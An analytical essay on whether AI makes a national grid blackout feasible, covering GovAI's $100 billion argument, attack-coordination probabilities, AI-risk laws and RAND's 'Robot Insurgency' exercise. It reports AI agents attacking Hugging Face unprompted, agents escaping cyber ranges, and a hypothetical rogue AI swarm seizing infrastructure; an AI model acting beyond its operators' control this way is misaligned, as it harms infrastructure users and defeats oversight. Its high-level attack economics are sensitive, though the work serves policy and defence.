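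Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, his reason is that defenders can't let an AI make changes freely, because it might break something the organisation needs. If a utility's AI disconnects the wrong controller, it could cause the outage the utility was trying to prevent, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes a machine has usually lost only some time. The NCSC therefore suggests automating the least risky work first, such as advising a person who then makes the change.

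Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that attackers can't let their agents act freely either. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, he points out that an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence can get its operator arrested, while an engineer whose AI breaks something faces, at worst, discipline or a lawsuit. The risk of arrest does constrain criminals within reach of the police, but it is a weak constraint on the states most likely to attack a grid. For example, the American charges against six Sandworm officers in 2020 didn't prevent the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2022.

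Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws. Defenders have an advantage in the long run, because once a manufacturer fixes a flaw, it is gone for everyone who installs the update. But systems remain vulnerable until their owners install it. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC expects a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Each owner has to fix their own devices one at a time, while an attacker can search thousands of systems at once and needs to find only one that is still missing an update.

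Governments have begun programmes to give defenders better tools, but utilities are badly placed to keep up with attackers. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to take offline any old system that they can't update or monitor properly. Energy companies have many such systems, which were never meant to connect to the internet, and updating one may mean stopping the equipment it runs. Disconnecting it is safer, but then someone has to travel to the site to adjust it.

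## Is a national blackout the right scenario to plan around?

An AI company deciding when to add expensive precautions should probably plan around something smaller than a national blackout. Matthew van der Merwe reached this conclusion in his July 2026 grid study for GovAI, which examines an AI-enabled attack that causes $100 billion of damage. The answer may differ for utilities and governments, which have to restore power whoever the attacker is.

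### GovAI's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. To cause $100 billion of damage, an attacker would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week.
2. The attacker could either damage critical equipment, or start a cascading blackout and then keep the power from coming back. Neither route has a single narrow technical bottleneck.
3. The main obstacle is coordination. The attacker needs enough operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.
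4. An AI that let less skilled attackers do this would probably pose more serious risks in other areas.
5. The leading states may already be able to do it. Outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation holds them back, so making the attack easier for them would have an unclear effect on the risk.

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed specifically at it. Attacks that cause $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier to carry out and may make better thresholds. The larger scenario is still useful for understanding the smaller ones.

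The second premise matters for capability thresholds. If every route to a long blackout depended on one rare skill, a company could test its models for that skill and act when a model acquired it. Without a skill common to every route, no single test gives a clear warning.

### Is the scale right?

If 100 million people lost power for a week, they would lose about 17 billion person-hours of electricity, so a total cost of $100 billion would come to about $6 per person-hour. The 2003 North American blackout gives a rough check. If the 50 million people affected were without power for a day on average, they lost 1.2 billion person-hours, and the cost estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion come to about $3 to $8 per person-hour.

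The 2015 attack on Ukraine cut off power to up to 225,000 customers for about three hours. Assuming 2.5 people per customer, that is about 1.7 million person-hours without power, or one ten-thousandth of the scenario's total. This matches GovAI's figure of four orders of magnitude.

The cost per hour would change during a blackout. It might rise after a few days as hospitals and water companies ran out of generator fuel, or fall as businesses found ways to cope. Some frightening estimates assume that society would break down. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, uses the experience of hurricanes to question whether a blackout would lead to catastrophic riots and looting. But the first premise doesn't depend on a precise cost, because even if each hour were ten times as expensive, the attack would have to be a thousand times larger than the one in 2015.

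### How much would an attacker have to damage?

In the Lloyd's scenario, damage to about fifty generators was enough to cause a long outage. A more sceptical threat model of the American grid, written in 2024, put the number at around 400, because operators could restart undamaged power stations within about a day. If attackers destroyed 10% of the generating capacity in the eastern interconnection, operators could soon restore about 90% of the service. An outage as long as the one Lloyd's described would require damage to 50 to 60% of the capacity.

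This supports GovAI's third premise, at least for attacks that rely on physical damage. But the one-day estimate may be optimistic. Spain and Portugal needed 13 to 16 hours to restore power with help from the French grid, and operators restarting the whole eastern interconnection would have much less outside help.

In the 2024 model, an outage can also outlast the damage because utilities may be afraid to reconnect. In 2021 criminals encrypted the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They did not touch the operational technology, but the company shut its pipeline anyway and kept it closed for six days, partly because it couldn't tell how exposed it was. A utility that didn't understand an attack might hesitate in the same way. But for 100 million people to lose power for a week, many utilities would have to hesitate at once, despite enormous pressure to restore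 it.

The same model includes a guess that the chance of a $100 billion attack is 0.1% to 1% a year. The AI part of that guess is out of date, because it relied on tests in which OpenAI's o1 models solved less than 4% of professional-level hacking exercises, and current AI models can take over a well-secured office network. The electricity part is probably less outdated, since utilities replace large equipment slowly.

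### Why coordination is hard

A hypothetical example shows why GovAI emphasizes coordination so heavily. Suppose an attacker has to disable 30 sites at the same moment and tries 40. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that exactly *k* succeed is C(40, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sites from 40. The chance that the attack works is the sum of these probabilities for every *k* from 30 to 40.

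In the last column of the table, each attempt also has an assumed 2% chance of alerting every utility in the country, which ends the operation.

| Sites attempted | Chance at each site | Chance that at least 30 succeed | The same, if one alert ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 40 | 70% | 31% | 14% |
| 80 | 50% | 99% | 20% |

An attacker with a 50% chance of success at any one site has almost no chance of succeeding at at least 30 of 40 sites. This barrier is strong but could weaken quickly, because raising the chance at each site to 70% makes the whole attack about 280 times as likely to succeed. A company that measured only how well its model attacked a single site would see a modest improvement and might miss the much larger increase in the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

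Doubling the number of attempts helps the attacker even more, provided nobody notices. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that if AI makes attempts cheap enough, criminals can profit even though most attempts fail. That holds for ransomware because each success brings in money separately. Someone planning a blackout gains little from successes that come months apart, and each extra attempt risks exposing the rest. In the table, the possibility of an alert cuts the chance of success with 80 attempts from 99% to 20%.

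### Can teams of AI agents do the coordinating?

The third premise may be the first to go out of date, because large teams of AI agents are supposed to be good at coordination. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases in September of state and criminal hackers using groups of agents to automate attacks. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause meaningful disruption.

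A state could easily afford to run the agents. Eighty attempts would cost about $13,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest office network. Real utilities have larger networks and people monitoring them, but even a hundred times that amount would be small for a government.

AI agents can easily time their attacks to the same moment. It is harder to get into dozens of utilities, learn how each one's equipment works, and stay hidden in all of them until the chosen day. AISI's published cyber ranges each simulate a single organisation, so they provide no direct evidence about whether AI can do this.

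GovAI's premise is therefore still plausible, but AI developers are working, for ordinary commercial reasons, to remove the obstacle it describes. A model that can manage a hundred software projects without losing track of any has some of the skills needed to manage a hundred intrusions.

### Shared software and shared defences

The calculation above treats the sites as independent, but many utilities buy the same equipment and software. Suppose all 40 sites use one product, and the attacker knows of a flaw that has a 50% chance of working everywhere and otherwise works nowhere. The chance of success at each site is still 50%, but the chance that the whole attack works rises from 0.1% to 50%.

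The 2024 threat model made the same point less formally. It predicted that attackers could reuse much of their work, and that attacking fifty generators would take far less than fifty times the effort of attacking one. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that a group of agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, is a precedent outside the grid. It spread by itself from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the US government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

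Sharing can also help defenders. One update can protect every site that installs it, and a monitoring service that spots an intruder at one utility can warn the others. Even without such defences, shared software doesn't always favour the attacker. If the attacker had an 80% chance of success at each site, separate flaws would give an 84% chance of disabling at least 30 sites, while a single shared flaw would give only an 80% chance. The attacker gains most from shared software when each site is hard to break into, which is when coordination would otherwise be the strongest barrier.

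Changes to the grid also affect the number of targets. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) expects that spreading generation, batteries and control systems across the country could make the grid more resilient, because an adversary would have to disrupt many more targets to cause a blackout. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the energy official, told McDonnell that a growing grid gives adversaries more places to attack. Both can be right, because having more targets helps an intruder who needs only one way in, even if it makes a blackout harder to cause.

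The benefit also depends on who controls the new equipment. The laboratory notes that companies called aggregators increasingly manage the power from many small solar panels and batteries. If one aggregator controls 100,000 batteries through a single system, an attacker may need to attack only that system.

### Would something worse happen first?

The fourth premise concerns amateurs and criminals, who may not always lack the money for a serious attempt. Knake's 2017 Council on Foreign Relations memorandum suggested that criminal groups could use ransom income to buy more sophisticated capabilities.

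*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a stronger claim than GovAI about such groups. It argues that widespread AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. For the grid, the coordination problem is a reason to doubt this, since a group that could hire an expert hacker would still be far from able to carry out a hundred simultaneous intrusions. The two positions still overlap, because GovAI accepts that an AI able to overcome that problem would be very dangerous, though it expects the worst of the danger to lie elsewhere.

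The most prominent recent warning is also about the internet rather than a national blackout. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

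That is more than GovAI's $100 billion, but the event is different. The quotations in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* show that Amodei was extrapolating from an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He was worried about loss of control, in which agents act against their operators' wishes, rather than misuse, and he was writing about computers in general. His warning is therefore not evidence that a directed attack on the grid has become easy. If he is right, though, AI could cause damage on this scale without anyone having to understand a power station, which supports GovAI's view that other dangers would come first.

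Many security experts think he is wrong. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched". Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute added that AI agents need a model and computing power, unlike the hijacked devices in a traditional botnet, which cost their controller little to run. A company can cut off an attacker who uses its model, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model has to pay for the computing. These limits would seriously constrain an attack on the whole internet, but they would constrain an attack on a hundred utilities much less.

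According to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, which summarises reporting by Axios, many AI industry insiders expect a catastrophic AI event within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack on financial services, internet access or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not treat such scenarios as inevitable.

The fourth premise could still fail if other industries improved their defences faster than utilities did. Utilities are slow to update their old equipment, so an AI that could no longer do much harm to a bank might still be able to harm a grid.

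### Would a state use it?

The fifth premise fits the peacetime record. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* notes that the Chinese hackers inside American energy systems have not caused outages. The premise also fits the cautious attackers in SaferAI's model of a large utility. Murray and colleagues assume these attackers aim for billions of dollars in direct losses, far below $100 billion.

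The same CSIS analysis suggests that China is also interested in causing disruption during a future conflict, when states are least likely to hold back. A state at war has less to fear from retaliation because its enemy is already attacking it. The reported American cyberattack on Venezuela's power supply supported a military raid.

States at war also have weapons other than cyberattacks. Physical attacks brought Ukraine's grid to the brink of collapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid*. But Russia can reach Ukraine's substations with ordinary missiles and drones. A country fighting the United States would find it much harder to reach American substations, and a missile fired at the mainland could start a nuclear war. A cyberattack might therefore be more attractive against the United States than it has been against Ukraine.

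Restraint in peacetime does not firmly limit the total risk of a national blackout. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a major war is 2% a year, that an enemy in such a war would have a 25% chance of causing a national blackout, and that the chance of one in peacetime is 0.1% a year. The total risk is then about 0.6% a year. If AI raised the wartime chance to 50%, the total would nearly double to about 1.1% a year, with peacetime restraint and the peacetime chance unchanged.

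Smaller states are the hardest case for GovAI's argument. A government such as Iran's or North Korea's may lack the operational capacity for a national blackout today, so AI could add more to its abilities than to China's or Russia's. It might also be less restrained if it expected to fall from power anyway. But such governments have the least experience of keeping many intrusions hidden for months, and a failed attempt would expose them to retaliation for no advantage.

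Even so, the scenario is not a good trigger for precautions at AI companies. A leading state can build its own models, and a smaller one can use open-weight models, so one company's restrictions would do little to stop either. Wartime risk matters much more to a grid operator's plans for restoring power, and a national blackout is a reasonable scenario for those plans even if it is unlikely.

### The damage levels in laws and company policies

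The levels of harm that lawmakers and AI companies have chosen for their rules differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The last column of this table gives a blackout of roughly the same cost as each level, at $6 per person-hour without power.

| Rule or proposal | People harmed | Damage | Blackout of similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | 7 million people for a day |
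| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same | The same, not counting lost share value | The same |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | No figure | No figure | – |
| The smaller grid attack | – | $10 billion | 70 million people for a day, or 10 million for a week |
| The larger grid attack | – | $100 billion | 100 million people for a week |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's 2023 policy | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 100 million people for two weeks or more |

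SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. To count as catastrophic, the harm must come from a single incident, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, instead used a "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year. One participant objected that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that worldwide, but a yearly total can include thousands of ordinary crimes, none of which comes near the law's $1 billion threshold.

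Two other details make SB 53 a poor fit for a blackout. First, it counts damage to property, but most of the cost of a blackout is lost business. An attack that cost the economy $10 billion but left the equipment intact might not reach the law's threshold of $1 billion in property damage, although a long blackout would probably meet its other threshold by killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Second, the law covers a cyberattack only if the AI carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the important steps. If a court considered that meaningful oversight, a similar attack on a grid could fall outside the law's definition.

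New York first chose a different threshold, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's figures and its condition about human oversight. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

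More states may follow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois among the states with such a law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements SB 53 to influence rules elsewhere in the country and abroad.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess the risk that their models enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. It lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. This avoids the difficulty of putting a price on a blackout, but it makes companies harder to compare.

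None of these figures triggers a response by itself. Under SB 53, the $1 billion level determines which risks a company has to consider, and the company then sets its own thresholds. The definition of severe harm in OpenAI's 2025 framework (see the table) has a similar role. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so the company could treat GPT-6 Astra as possibly Critical without anyone having to show that it could black out a city. This is some evidence for GovAI's fourth premise, since a general test of hacking ability gave a warning before any test specific to the grid did.

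### Is $10 billion a better level?

A $10 billion attack on the grid would still be about a thousand times larger than the 2015 attack on Ukraine. Its main advantage as a planning scenario is that it requires less of the attacker. In the $100 billion version, the attacker has to keep the power off for a week. At $10 billion, a cascading blackout that cut off 70 million people for a day would be enough, even if operators then restored power normally. The attacker could therefore skip destroying equipment or blocking restoration, which is the hardest part of the operation.

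An outage affecting 10 million people for a week would cost about the same but would require a different attack. It would involve fewer utilities, and the attacker would have to prevent them from recovering. An AI might make one of these attacks much easier and have little effect on the other, so a company can't design a test from a $10 billion threshold without also knowing which kind of attack to test for.

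But models will reach a lower level sooner, and a company that adds burdensome precautions too early may slow down useful work, including grid defense. Whether acting early is worthwhile depends on the precaution. Checking the identity of customers who want a model's full hacking abilities causes fairly little disruption and helps against many kinds of attack, so a company could reasonably do it long before a $10 billion blackout became possible. Withholding a model from everyone is much more disruptive and needs stronger evidence. For that decision, a company would learn more from testing whether its model can stay hidden in dozens of defended networks at once than from another estimate of what a blackout would cost.

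## What have exercises and war games shown?

No government has had to respond to an AI-enabled attack on its national grid, so most of the evidence about how governments would cope comes from exercises. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through how they would respond to an invented crisis. On a live cyber range, teams defend working computers against a "red team" of friendly hackers.

A tabletop exercise can reveal that two agencies both expect to be in charge, or that a minister would want information nobody collects, but it can't test whether a decision would work. If a player orders a utility to disconnect its control systems, the organisers assume that it happens. On a cyber range, the defenders have to disconnect the systems themselves and may cut off the power by mistake, but the people who would decide whether to retaliate are usually absent.

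Strictly speaking, a war game also needs someone to play the attacker and react to what the defenders do. Many exercises, including RAND's, follow a script instead.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a tabletop exercise that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation, which let RAND repeat the exercise with different people. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

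In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

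The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. It would be hard for a president to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

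The players therefore looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

The four groups also found that they lacked the means to do much of what they wanted. All of them wanted to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down everything, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to disconnect, they fell back on the government's list of critical sectors, which names whole industries. They also asked how their emergency measures would affect the rest of society.

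Players also asked for a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, backup systems for infrastructure, and a back channel to China set up in advance. They noted that most of the people who understand advanced AI work for private companies, so the government might need their help with the analysis.

These findings come from 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government staff, seven of them senior enough to count as principals. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between sessions, and its own observers decided afterwards which issues had mattered most.

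Attribution featured prominently partly because RAND withheld the attacker's identity. The players also preferred incompatible responses, which is more informative because the script didn't require it. A report in The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a similar result from other tabletop exercises. In the China and Russia scenarios, doubt about who was responsible held players back from quick retaliation, and one player described the need to "hurry up and wait".

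### What does a rogue AI teach about misuse?

RAND emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large, although it acknowledged that nobody knows how such a crisis would begin. The players didn't learn about the rogue AI until the second turn. Their first hour or so was effectively an exercise about misuse, because a cabinet might not be able to tell an attack that people direct from one that an AI starts by itself.

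The no-regret measures therefore apply to misuse too, but much of the second turn does not. The players wanted to understand the AI's psychology and find ways to counterattack it, whereas a government facing a human attacker can threaten punishment or negotiate. Some cases may fall in between, such as Paul Nakasone's example of state hackers who lose control of their AI agent. Some RAND players wanted a way to tell accidents from intentional attacks, which would matter a great deal in that case.

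Leaders who wrongly blamed China for a runaway AI's attack might start a conflict with a country whose help they needed. If they instead mistook a Chinese attack for the work of a runaway AI, they might share details of their defences with the attacker. A state could encourage this second mistake by falsely claiming that its AI agents had escaped.

The players in the exercise learned the truth after a week, which was probably optimistic. After the attack on Poland's energy system in December 2025, Britain and the EU took more than six months to name a Russian agency publicly, and security companies still disagreed with them. Governments may have reached their conclusions earlier in private. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report on a Newsweek investigation, CISA warned in 2022 that the first two days after a cyberattack could bring confusion, communication problems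 and the loss of digital evidence. Investing in faster attribution is sensible, but response plans should also work before the attacker is known.

### Exercises on the grid

Utilities and armed forces run much larger exercises than RAND does. The participation figures in the table come from SecurityWeek (2025), Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* and The Irish Times (2026).

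| Exercise | Format | Who takes part | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx VIII, November 2025 | Utilities practise their own plans for two days, then executives hold a tabletop | More than 370 organisations | A hostile state, in the script |
| Liberty Eclipse, held yearly | Hands-on training on systems like the utilities' own | Utilities, industry experts and officials | A red team imitating four kinds of attacker |
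| Locked Shields 2026 | Live range with nearly 70 industrial control devices | 16 defending teams | Red teams |
| Cyber Coalition 2026 | Virtual copies of national systems, over seven days | About 1,800 people from 34 countries | A NATO red team |

GridEx is the best test of whether many organisations can work together. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, has held it every two years since 2011. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that participation rose 48% from 2023, though SecurityWeek attributes part of the increase to new, easier ways to take part. The SANS Institute's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page* describes the premise as a coordinated attack by a nation-state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. This breadth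 is useful because a real attacker might combine cyberattacks with physical ones, as the United States may have done in Venezuela.

NERC published lessons from GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026, with recommendations from both the utilities' exercise and the executives' tabletop. The previous round, GridEx VII, tested how to restore the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack and had more than 15,000 participants, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. Daily Energy Insider reported that the executives in GridEx VII recommended ways to keep voice and data communications working, plans for long disruptions to energy markets, and better coordination between governments and industry.

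One of RAND's four groups also worried that a rogue AI might have compromised the telephone and internet networks the government needed for its response. This finding is more convincing because two very different exercises produced it. Utilities have to talk to one another constantly while restoring a grid.

GridEx participants mostly practise procedures, while Locked Shields teams work with equipment that responds to their actions. For the 2026 exercise, the SANS Institute built a working power generation system from real industrial controllers, operators' workstations and 100 virtual machines. According to Computer Weekly's account, written before the event, teams would see turbines slow and circuit breakers open. The aim was to keep the electricity flowing as well as to stop the intruders. Usual IT remedies, such as restarting or updating a computer, may be unsafe when that computer is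 running a turbine.

Liberty Eclipse includes a wider range of attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid* traces it to a 2018 project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, on restoring power after a cyberattack. The Department of Energy then opened the training to utilities and held the first full-scale exercise in 2022 on an island off New York. The red team imitates noisy amateurs, criminals stealing data, attackers who want only disruption, and skilled intruders who stay hidden and aim for a particular physical effect. SaferAI's infrastructure scenarios left out the amateurs. The red team designs its attacks months in advance from current intelligence about known techniques, which makes the training realistic but less likely to reveal anything new.

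### Leaving AI out

In Cyber Coalition 2026, national teams defended virtual versions of their own countries' systems for the first time. Ireland had two teams protecting its grid, with 18 people from the electricity company ESB. Sandra Murphy of the Irish Defence Forces said that one team lost control for 10 to 15 minutes and the other never did. She also saw a lot of red on the map of other countries' grids.

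Alan Sewell, a lead planner, told The Irish Times that the exercise does not currently use AI. The planners are cautious because of security and ethical concerns. Their caution is understandable, since an AI agent that escaped the cyber range could attack real systems, and AI companies have already had such escapes. But the exercise therefore leaves out the change that NATO's own officials are most worried about. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the alliance's assistant secretary general for cyber, said that week that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it could fall from years to hours or even minutes.

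A human red team also can't launch as many attacks as AI makes possible. Suppose a defending team has a 95% chance of stopping each intrusion, independently of the others. Its chance of stopping every intrusion would be about 77% if there were five (0.95⁵), but less than 1% if there were a hundred (0.95¹⁰⁰). One successful intrusion wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout, but a team that did well against a few dozen hackers could still be overwhelmed by large numbers of cheap AI agents.

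In AISI's tests, AI models attacked undefended networks, and the teams in Cyber Coalition did not face AI attackers. An exercise that put capable AI attackers up against trained defenders, on an isolated range with physical equipment, would be much more informative than either. Letting the defenders use AI too would make it a fairer test for them.

### The plan for a "Black" incident

RAND's players said the United States needed a detailed response plan before such a crisis and hadn't done the necessary thinking. The country has a general plan, first published in 2016. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision of that plan, grades incidents from Level 0 to Level 5. According to the newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, the levels run from "White", for an unconfirmed or trivial incident, to "Black", for an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, government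 stability or human life. Public comment closed in February 2025, and the newspaper still described the revision as a draft in November 2026.

Under the draft, CISA leads in helping victims protect their systems, the FBI and Justice Department lead the investigation, and a centre under the director of national intelligence coordinates intelligence. An incident at Level 3 or above counts as "significant", and these agencies can then form a group to coordinate the response. A private company leads the response on its own network, typically without federal involvement.

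The draft says it is not a step-by-step manual. It is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government, so any power to order the selective shutdowns that RAND's players wanted would have to come from other laws. It covers only the cyber part of an incident, while separate emergency plans cover the physical consequences. The two would be hard to separate in a blackout, because engineers may be afraid to reconnect a substation until investigators can tell them whether the intruder has gone.

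Leadership is another weakness. CSIS points out that CISA is supposed to coordinate the national response but has no clear authority to direct other agencies. CSIS recommends a physical operations centre where officials could work together if digital communications failed, a concern also raised at GridEx and RAND.

The agencies may also fail to activate the plan's coordination group. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, published by the US Army War College, examines three incidents with effects across the country. Two never met the threshold for "significant", which badly hampered coordination. AI could make this more common by letting attackers launch many small attacks at once. The draft lets officials count related incidents together, but someone first has to notice that they are related, which would be hard if a hundred small water companies and power plants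 each reported what looked like a minor local problem.

POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance under which utilities should assume that, in a conflict, attackers already have some access to their operational technology and outside help may not arrive. Utilities should also prepare to operate in isolation for weeks or months. An exercise based on these assumptions would be harder than one in which the intruder starts outside the network and the telephones work.

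AI companies would have to take part in the response to a real attack, because they can trace how an attacker used their models and may be best able to explain what an unfamiliar agent is doing. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) recommends regular tabletop exercises that bring companies together with government and non-profit groups. It also recommends that AI companies help update CISA's incident response instructions. *Entrepreneur*'s report on AI leaders "privately gaming out" a catastrophe suggests that the industry already holds such discussions, but little is public about their format or results. A private exercise may improve a company's own plans, but utilities can't learn from it and outsiders can't check whether the company fixed what went wrong.

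### How much can an exercise prove?

Four sessions are too few to show how leaders in general would behave. All four RAND groups wanted to be able to shut down selected machines, but even if only 47% of similar groups wanted this, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all four did (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). RAND also invited many of its players because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so a real cabinet might think differently.

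Planners answer the complaint about small samples by saying that exercises are for finding gaps, not for measuring probabilities. Smith and colleagues make a similar case for using games to explore a problem whose important factors are still unclear. The planners' answer is a good one, because someone has to notice a gap only once. If one group in five would spot a particular gap, the chance that at least one group spots it is 59% over four sessions and 89% over ten. Only one RAND group raised the failure of ordinary communications, which may have been among the most useful points anyone made.

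Failures in exercises are more informative than successes, because a team that fails despite months of notice would probably also fail in a real attack. Organisers sometimes treat a good performance as evidence of readiness, but it may partly reflect the chance to prepare. Murphy said the Irish teams "came out in very good shape", and they may well be good, but they knew when the attack would come and brought extra staff from the electricity company. GridEx VIII began on a Tuesday in November, whereas the attackers in Poland struck between Christmas and New Year, during snowstorms.

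Players also know that nobody will die. Some in the RAND exercise suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics, against the rogue AI. A real president would have to consider what else such a weapon might destroy. Real leaders might be more cautious than players, or more aggressive if people had died in an American city.

Exercises also achieve little if nobody closes the gaps they find. Manny Cancel, who ran the NERC centre that organises GridEx, said of its lessons that "we have no use if we don't put them into practice". His centre was preparing an action plan, and some companies had already begun to act on the 2023 recommendations. In RTO Insider's *NERC: GridEx Lessons Already In Use*, NERC and federal officials said the 2021 exercise had helped the industry prepare for current threats. These are the organisers' own assessments, and they don't show how many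 utilities made changes.

Government rules for following up on lessons are weak. The draft response plan requires a report within 30 days after the coordination group has handled a real incident, but asks organisations to adopt lessons only "to the extent practicable". In its new strategy, CISA promises modernised exercises and a plan with measures of success within 180 days, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). Including a count of how many past recommendations utilities have carried out among those measures would fill a gap in the evidence.

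The RAND report lists seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five plans that players wanted, but it doesn't give costs or rank them. To decide which gaps to close first, planners need some idea of how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do.

Repeating an exercise with one gap closed would help planners choose between investing in faster attribution and investing in backup systems. RAND has proposed letting future players identify the attacker quickly, or running a version of the scenario in which infrastructure is better protected. If players who know who attacked them still can't keep the water and power running, the money may be better spent on backup systems.

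## What would count as success, and which strategies could reach it?

Planners can't choose between faster attribution and better backup systems until they know what they are trying to achieve. A theory of victory is meant to define that goal. Convergence Analysis developed its version for risks that could end or permanently cripple humanity, so some of its standards have to change for blackouts, which are a different kind of disaster.

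### What Convergence Analysis asks for

Every theory of victory aims for a lasting safe state, which Convergence calls an endgame. It has to be secure, meaning humanity could expect to go hundreds or thousands of years without an existential catastrophe from AI. It also has to keep humanity's options open, so Convergence would reject a regime that prevented every AI disaster by freezing society forever.

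The strategy must be plausible, unlike a plan to persuade every major AI company to stop work immediately and voluntarily. It must also be specific enough to act on, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify. The theory should also hold across all plausible scenarios. Convergence doubts that any single plan could do this and expects a good theory to be a set of conditional plans, with an endgame and strategy for each scenario.

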